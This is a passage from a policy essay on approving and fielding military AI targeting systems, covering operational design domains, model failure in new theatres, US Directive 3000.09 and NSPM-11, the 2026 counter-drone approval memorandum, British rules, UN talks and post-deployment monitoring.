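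Adding a second model doesn't remove this difficulty. CNAS imagines two attack drones from different manufacturers approaching the same vehicle in 2035. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents anyone from settling the matter. If the drones attack only when both models identify a tank, an opponent can protect a tank by fooling either model. If they attack when either model identifies a tank, fooling one can cause an attack on friendly soldiers. Requiring agreement is clearly better for avoiding wrongful attacks, but it lets some real tanks escape.

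The main objection to this third view is that it gives commanders too little information. Someone deciding whether to send the aircraft over a road that civilians also use needs an estimate of how often it will mistake a bus for a military truck, and a list of past tests doesn't provide one for future disguises. The objection is fair, but the alternative is an average from conditions that an opponent has every reason to change. A commander who knows that the worst result so far was a 30% failure rate is better informed than one who has seen only a 1% average.

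Restrictions are also easy to ignore under pressure. If the approved models don't suit the local terrain in the first days of a war, commanders will be tempted to use them anyway, just when the evidence about them is weakest.

### Whether human crews do any better

Defenders of military AI often reply, correctly, that people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a wrong classification partly because the Army had trained them to. Manson told Hendrix that in Afghanistan in 2001, the battery ran out in a device American troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans.

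People can also be slower than a model. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the Maven team later ran a model on the same video, the model detected him in less than a second. The team presumably chose this one video because the analyst had nearly missed the man, so it shows that a model can help, but not how often.

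*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, gives Maven's success rate in tests as about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and notes that Maven did worse outside deserts. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) likewise states that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. A model that gets 60% right on a million images may still find more vehicles than a person who gets 84% right on a hundred, provided that somebody can deal with the false detections.

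Human errors also vary more between crews than a frozen model's errors vary between copies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an opponent has found a disguise that always defeats the model. If 100 aircraft carry the model, the expected number of failures is 30, but either all of them will fail or none will. If 100 crews each have an independent 30% chance of being fooled, the expected number is again 30, but the chance that more than half are fooled is well below one in a thousand. Real crews aren't fully independent, because they share training and doctrine. Even so, an army can usually survive 30 scattered mistakes more easily than the same mistake by all 100 aircraft on one day.

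The reply about human crews works best as an argument against demanding perfection. It is reasonable to use a model that fails 10% of the time in snow if the only alternative is a tired observer who fails 20% of the time. But that comparison requires measuring both failure rates in the same snow conditions. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge whether its models were better or worse than people because it had no human baseline. The 84% figure from later tests doesn't measure how well those analysts would have done in a Ukrainian winter.

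## How military approval uses these limits

Armed forces rarely use the term "operational design domain" in approvals. They state the same limits as mission profiles, test conditions, safety restrictions or rules of engagement, and a different office usually writes each one. A limit on where troops may use a weapon therefore protects people only if every document, from first to last, includes it.

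### From the requirement to the commander's orders

The steps vary between countries and programmes, and some of them overlap. In outline, the American ones look like this.

| Step | What it settles | How the domain appears |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | what the force needs | a mission profile with terrain, climate, threats and hours of use |
| Test and evaluation | what the system can and can't do | the conditions in the trials and the threats the testers imitated |
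| Safety release | whether troops can handle the system without undue danger | known hazards and the restrictions that go with them |
| Legal review | whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully | the expected use, with any legal restrictions |
| Senior policy review | whether the department accepts this degree of autonomy | limits on targets, time and area |
| Commander's instructions | how one unit uses the system on one operation | approved areas, times and targets |

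Suppose an army arms the small aircraft that detects vehicles, whose model works only within 675 metres of a car. The requirement is for a weapon that can find vehicles from up to 400 metres above the ground. The test report records the 675-metre limit, but the safety release leaves it out because it deals mostly with the warhead and the launcher. If the crew's manual then gives only a maximum altitude of 400 metres, a crew can obey it and still point the camera 15 degrees below the horizon, at a car more than 1,500 metres away. Each document is accurate, but the crew doesn't learn about the 675-metre limit from the manual. A single list of limits that every later document must cite would prevent this.

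The legal review has a basis in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on speeding up such reviews.

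Lawyers need some description of the expected use to answer the Article 36 question. A weapon that attacks any large metal object might be lawful against warships on an empty sea and unlawful in a harbour full of ferries. If the weapon uses a learned model, the lawyers also need its failure rates in the expected conditions, because a weapon that can't reliably distinguish a military truck from a bus may be impossible to aim lawfully where both are present. Even after a weapon passes the review, the commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful.

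### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The senior policy review comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly on 25 January 2023. Several of the directive's requirements serve the same purpose as an operational design domain, though it never uses that term.

Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as expected in realistic operating environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. It must also be robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

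This covers most of what a civil certifier would ask for: evidence inside the domain, a boundary, and a response if the system leaves it. The word "practicable" means testers need to imitate only what an opponent could plausibly do. (It is much less clear whether any test can satisfy the clause on adversaries for a model that recognises vehicles on land.) But the Directive sets no failure rate and no maximum time or area. A commander who intends a weapon to search 500 square kilometres for six hours can comply as long as the weapon stays within those limits.

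Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. If a semi-autonomous drone loses its link, it must not choose new targets.

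An operator can also select a "specific target group", and the exemption then depends on what that phrase covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

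They probably shouldn't, at least without asking. A tank moving at 30 km/h can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. That area may also contain other tanks and objects the model mistakes for tanks, so the operator's choice becomes less specific with every minute. A time limit on the selection would fix this better than a longer definition.

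The Directive's categories also depend partly on how people operate a weapon. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but have been fielded with an operator who approves each engagement. Testers can check that approval step if software enforces it, but if only a procedure requires it, a tired crew can skip it or a new order can remove it. The drone would then be operating as a different kind of weapon from the one the crew was authorised to use.

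### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promotes faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

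The memorandum defines "reliability" as performing as required "under given conditions", which an approval tied to a domain can support. "Robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that requires evidence from outside the domain, where developers usually have the least. The requirement is easier to meet if "a level of performance" can include a safe fallback, such as breaking off an attack, but the definition doesn't specify whether it can. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so it roughly covers the runtime monitor and whatever responds to it.

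The White House wants contracts or other means to stop any company from materially modifying a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision would help keep a model frozen after testing. Without it, a supplier could quietly replace the weights, leaving the military with test results for a model it no longer had.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He summarised the 2023 safeguards as procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an adversary. He feared that a rushed update could weaken them and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked six questions, including how the new rules would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon has staff assigned to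 reducing civilian harm.

His less obvious argument concerns bases abroad. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the US had fielded too quickly. This motive to push a weapon outside its domain exists even when no battle is under way, and testers who think only about an enemy hiding its tanks would miss it.

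Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported about a week after the letter that he hadn't yet received any. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who was responsible for updating the Directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would require human judgement in planning attacks, turn some of the Directive's testing rules into law, and require incidents to be reported to Congress. It had not reached the floor in June.

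The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of late November, no update to the January 2023 directive appears to be public, so the changes an update would make are unknown. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated revision as a proposal and linked to the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it. In April it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without public disclosure, and the approval became known only through a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, after Bloomberg reviewed a copy.

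The targeting doctrine envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and warns against relying too much on AI output. A person who only monitors has less time to notice that a weapon has left its approved limits than one who starts each action, so moving people into that role would make the weapon's own monitor and fallback more important.

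### When an approval carries over

A force that buys one system for 50 bases can't repeat every test at each base, so it has to decide when an existing approval is sufficient. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on this question for counter-drone systems, which include sensors, jammers and weapons for stopping small drones. Some of these systems contain learned models, but many don't. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement. Under the memorandum, once a weapon has passed a safety review, the armed services may not carry out another for the "same system, configuration and use case" unless a material change has brought a new risk.

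ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum also requires approvers to use clearances and test results from other services or agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. If the risk appears low or manageable in testing, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to Hegseth's office.

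The announcement doesn't define a material change, so it is unclear whether a new theatre of operations counts. The system and its configuration stay the same, and "protect an airfield from small drones" describes the use case equally well in Arizona and Poland. It seems better to read the exception as covering more than changes to the equipment or its purpose, because the words "same system, configuration and use case" already exclude almost all of those. The exception also isn't explicitly limited to changes in the equipment, and the rule on borrowed clearances refers to "the same threat", which suggests that a new enemy tactic can prevent a clearance from being borrowed.

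Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to change the risks fundamentally. A new theatre or a new tactic can be enough to require one. But this test applies only to weapons that need senior review, and a supervised gun that defends a base against drones will often be exempt.

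An invented example shows why location can matter. A desert base protects its runway with a camera model that distinguishes drones from birds. About 20 birds fly past each day, and the model mistakes 1% of them for drones, so the crew gets a false alarm about every five days. The same system, with the same configuration and use case, then goes to a coastal base where 2,000 birds fly past each day. Even at the same 1% error rate, the crew gets 20 false alarms a day. If gulls look more like fixed-wing drones and the model mistakes 5% of the coastal birds for drones, the crew gets 100 a day.

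A new tactic can make a system ineffective without making it less safe to operate. Jammers don't stop fibre-optic drones like those in Ukraine. If such drones appear near a base, its jammer is as safe to switch on as before, so a safety review would find no new risk in the equipment, but the jammer won't protect the base from them. A safety approval can therefore still hold when the evidence that the system works no longer does, and a commander who has only the approval may wrongly believe the base is defended.

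It makes more sense to ask which parts of the evidence depend on what has changed.

| Evidence | New theatre | New enemy tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives and launcher are safe to handle | carries over if heat, cold and salt stay within the tested range | carries over |
| Radio emissions don't disrupt other equipment | check against local frequencies | carries over |
| Model distinguishes drones from birds and friendly aircraft | check again | check again |
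| System stops the drones it detects | carries over if the drones and weather are similar | check again |
| Use is lawful | check if civilians are closer or the targets differ | check if the response to the tactic differs |

This would satisfy much of the demand for speed, since handling and explosives tests can be slow and rarely need repeating. Checking the model can also be fairly quick. If the model fails at least 20% of the time in the new place, 14 independent trials will produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. A few days of trials can therefore reveal a failure rate that high, although showing a rate below 1% would still take 299 trials without a failure.

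The case for speed is strong where drones already threaten a base. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesman for the counter-drone task force describes "treating administrative delay as risk". That is reasonable, because attacks can succeed while a base waits for a defence. Suppose drones attack a base once every 50 days on average, a new weapon would stop 60% of the attacks, and a site check takes 30 days. Waiting for the check lets through an average of 0.36 attacks that the weapon would have stopped.

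Now suppose there is a 25% chance that something about the site makes the weapon fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 100 days. Using the weapon during the 30-day check then adds 0.075 accidents on average. Starting at once is better unless an accident is more than about five times as bad as a drone attack. An accident is probably not that bad at a remote outpost, but it could easily be near a civilian airport, and the memorandum mainly concerns bases and infrastructure inside the United States.

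These numbers support using the weapon early but not skipping the check, since going without it for the remaining 335 days of the year would add another 0.84 accidents. The memorandum allows an interim approval that expires unless the crew completes the check, which keeps most of the benefit of speed at much lower risk. That lower risk depends largely on the expiry date being enforced.

The case for retesting rests mostly on experience. The Patriot battery at Dhahran and Project Maven's models both performed badly after moving to a new theatre. People who treated these systems as already proven had no reason to look for the conditions that made them fail. Retesting everything takes time, and some repeat reviews surely check nothing that has changed. But a rule against repetition can save time safely only if somebody first compares the old domain with the new conditions.

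The paperwork makes reviewers less likely to make that comparison. They have to explain a refusal, but apparently don't have to explain why the old evidence still applies when they approve. Under a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, officials are to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction also removed a sentence about the legal post that would help coordinate a fielding review. This seems to be tidying up, because the same edit removed other references to that post, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon has dropped the review. Attaching a short written comparison of old and new conditions to every borrowed approval would mean approvals needed some justification too, without adding much delay.

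### Reviewing a weapon while engineers build it

Retraining makes the problem harder, because the system changes as well as its surroundings. Wood and Hamilton point out that models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre, but that testing and evaluation can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version. If a supplier releases a version every 30 days and testing takes 60, it has two newer versions ready by the time the military approves one. Small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to follow, so testers can't safely assume that the next version will behave like the last.

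To address this, Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where engineers could consult them at the company's discretion. Review would then run alongside development instead of beginning when the weapon is almost finished, when fixing any defect means reworking every version built on it. The advisers would support the legal review, the 3000.09 review and the tests, which all draw on the same evidence, without adding a new layer of oversight. Wood and Hamilton don't think cutting red tape would solve the problem, since less paperwork doesn't make a model easier to test. They also note that many rules that look unnecessary were written in response to past accidents, some of them deadly.

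Involving military advisers and lawyers early would probably help most with writing down the operational design domain. An adviser who has served with the units that will use a drone can tell engineers in the first month that crews will fly it at dusk over villages, before anyone collects the wrong training data. A lawyer can point out which errors matter legally. Fixing either omission after two years is much more expensive.

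The proposal does less for retesting. Suppose preparing scenarios and answering legal questions takes 40 of the 60 days, and trials take the other 20. Early advice might remove most of the 40, but the trials still have to use the finished weights. Advisers who sit with a company's engineers may also come to share their optimism, and a company that controls when to ask for advice can avoid awkward subjects. Wood and Hamilton call the idea "no silver bullet". It seems worth trying as long as someone outside the company still makes the decision.

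### British rules and the UN talks

Britain has no close equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and makes a senior officer in each main defence organisation responsible for applying it. JSP 936 is based partly on the ministry's principle of reliability, which requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits and teams to keep reviewing those limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context.

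That makes a new context an explicit reason to re-examine the evidence, which is more cautious than the counter-drone memorandum. But JSP 936 doesn't specify how different the context has to be, so a British official who needs to use a system in a different theatre from the one it was tested in still has to make the same judgement as an American one. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation. Neither country's policy sets a threshold for failure rate or coverage.

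At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, government experts have discussed draft measures that would write similar limits into international rules. States would limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Diplomats from very different countries have been willing to discuss few other parts of an operational design domain in detail.

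The draft limits would reduce the damage a weapon can do, but they wouldn't ensure that its model works. A drone that may attack only tanks, for 30 minutes, within 2 kilometres of a given point can still mistake a tractor for a tank in fog. The limits omit light, weather and navigation signals, which often determine whether the model is right, so developers would need to add these conditions for each weapon.

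None of this is binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both accounts can be true because the convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough. The 128 member states will keep working until 2028 on a possible framework, which may not be binding. For now, limits on time and area come from national policy, which a government can change by itself, as the American update shows.

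### Who keeps a fielded system inside its limits

Once a unit has the system, several people share the job of keeping it within its domain. The programme office controls which version of the model is installed. Maintenance crews keep the lens clean and the sensors calibrated. The commander picks the area and the time, and the operator watches the system and stops it if necessary. Each of them can take the system outside its domain without the others noticing. For example, a workshop might fit a replacement camera that the model has never been tested with.

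Someone also has to collect reports from all the crews, because one crew will rarely see enough failures to recognise a pattern. A US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report of October 2026 suggests that this isn't always planned for. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of 10 officials, each from a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage this.

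The ten are a small part of more than 300 such projects, some were at an early stage, and an answer of "don't know" doesn't mean "no". The staffing figures are harder to discount. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled as of February 2026, and according to the report, the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest.

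Military aviation has long relied on pilots to handle situations the documents don't cover. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) explains that US Navy officials who issue a flight clearance certify that an aircraft can carry out its mission safely when flown by a qualified pilot. Engineers justify the aircraft's limits with analysis and tests. Pilots qualify largely through trust, because a commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions.

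A naval clearance can therefore work fairly well even with gaps in its written domain. If a helicopter crew finds a loose tarpaulin in the landing zone, the pilot will probably land elsewhere, even if no document mentions tarpaulins. Without a pilot, either the written limits have to cover the tarpaulin or the aircraft has to detect that something is wrong without a specific rule for it.

Costello tried to turn the pilot's judgement into requirements. He broke down the task of choosing a landing zone and landing a helicopter there, wrote a specification for when the machine may act alone, and analysed it with formal methods. The resulting protocol has eight assessments. If each has two answers, there are 256 possible outcomes, few enough for engineers to check them all. For example, one rule makes a landing zone invalid if the wind is outside its limits.

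He then analysed flight tests of a real autonomous system doing this task. It could land under controlled conditions, but it couldn't complete the task in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. This is one system, tested several years ago, and newer ones may cope with more. The result still complicates the case for giving an autonomous aircraft the same kind of clearance as a crewed one, because that clearance was never meant to cover unanticipated conditions without a pilot.

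Costello also simulated how an aircraft's picture of its surroundings gets worse as its infrared and radar sensors degrade, using 729 combinations of sensor error. He proposes measuring the point at which the picture becomes too poor for a sound decision. A clearance could then require the aircraft to break off before reaching that point. The measure covers known sensor errors, so it would catch a drifting radar but probably not the tarpaulin.
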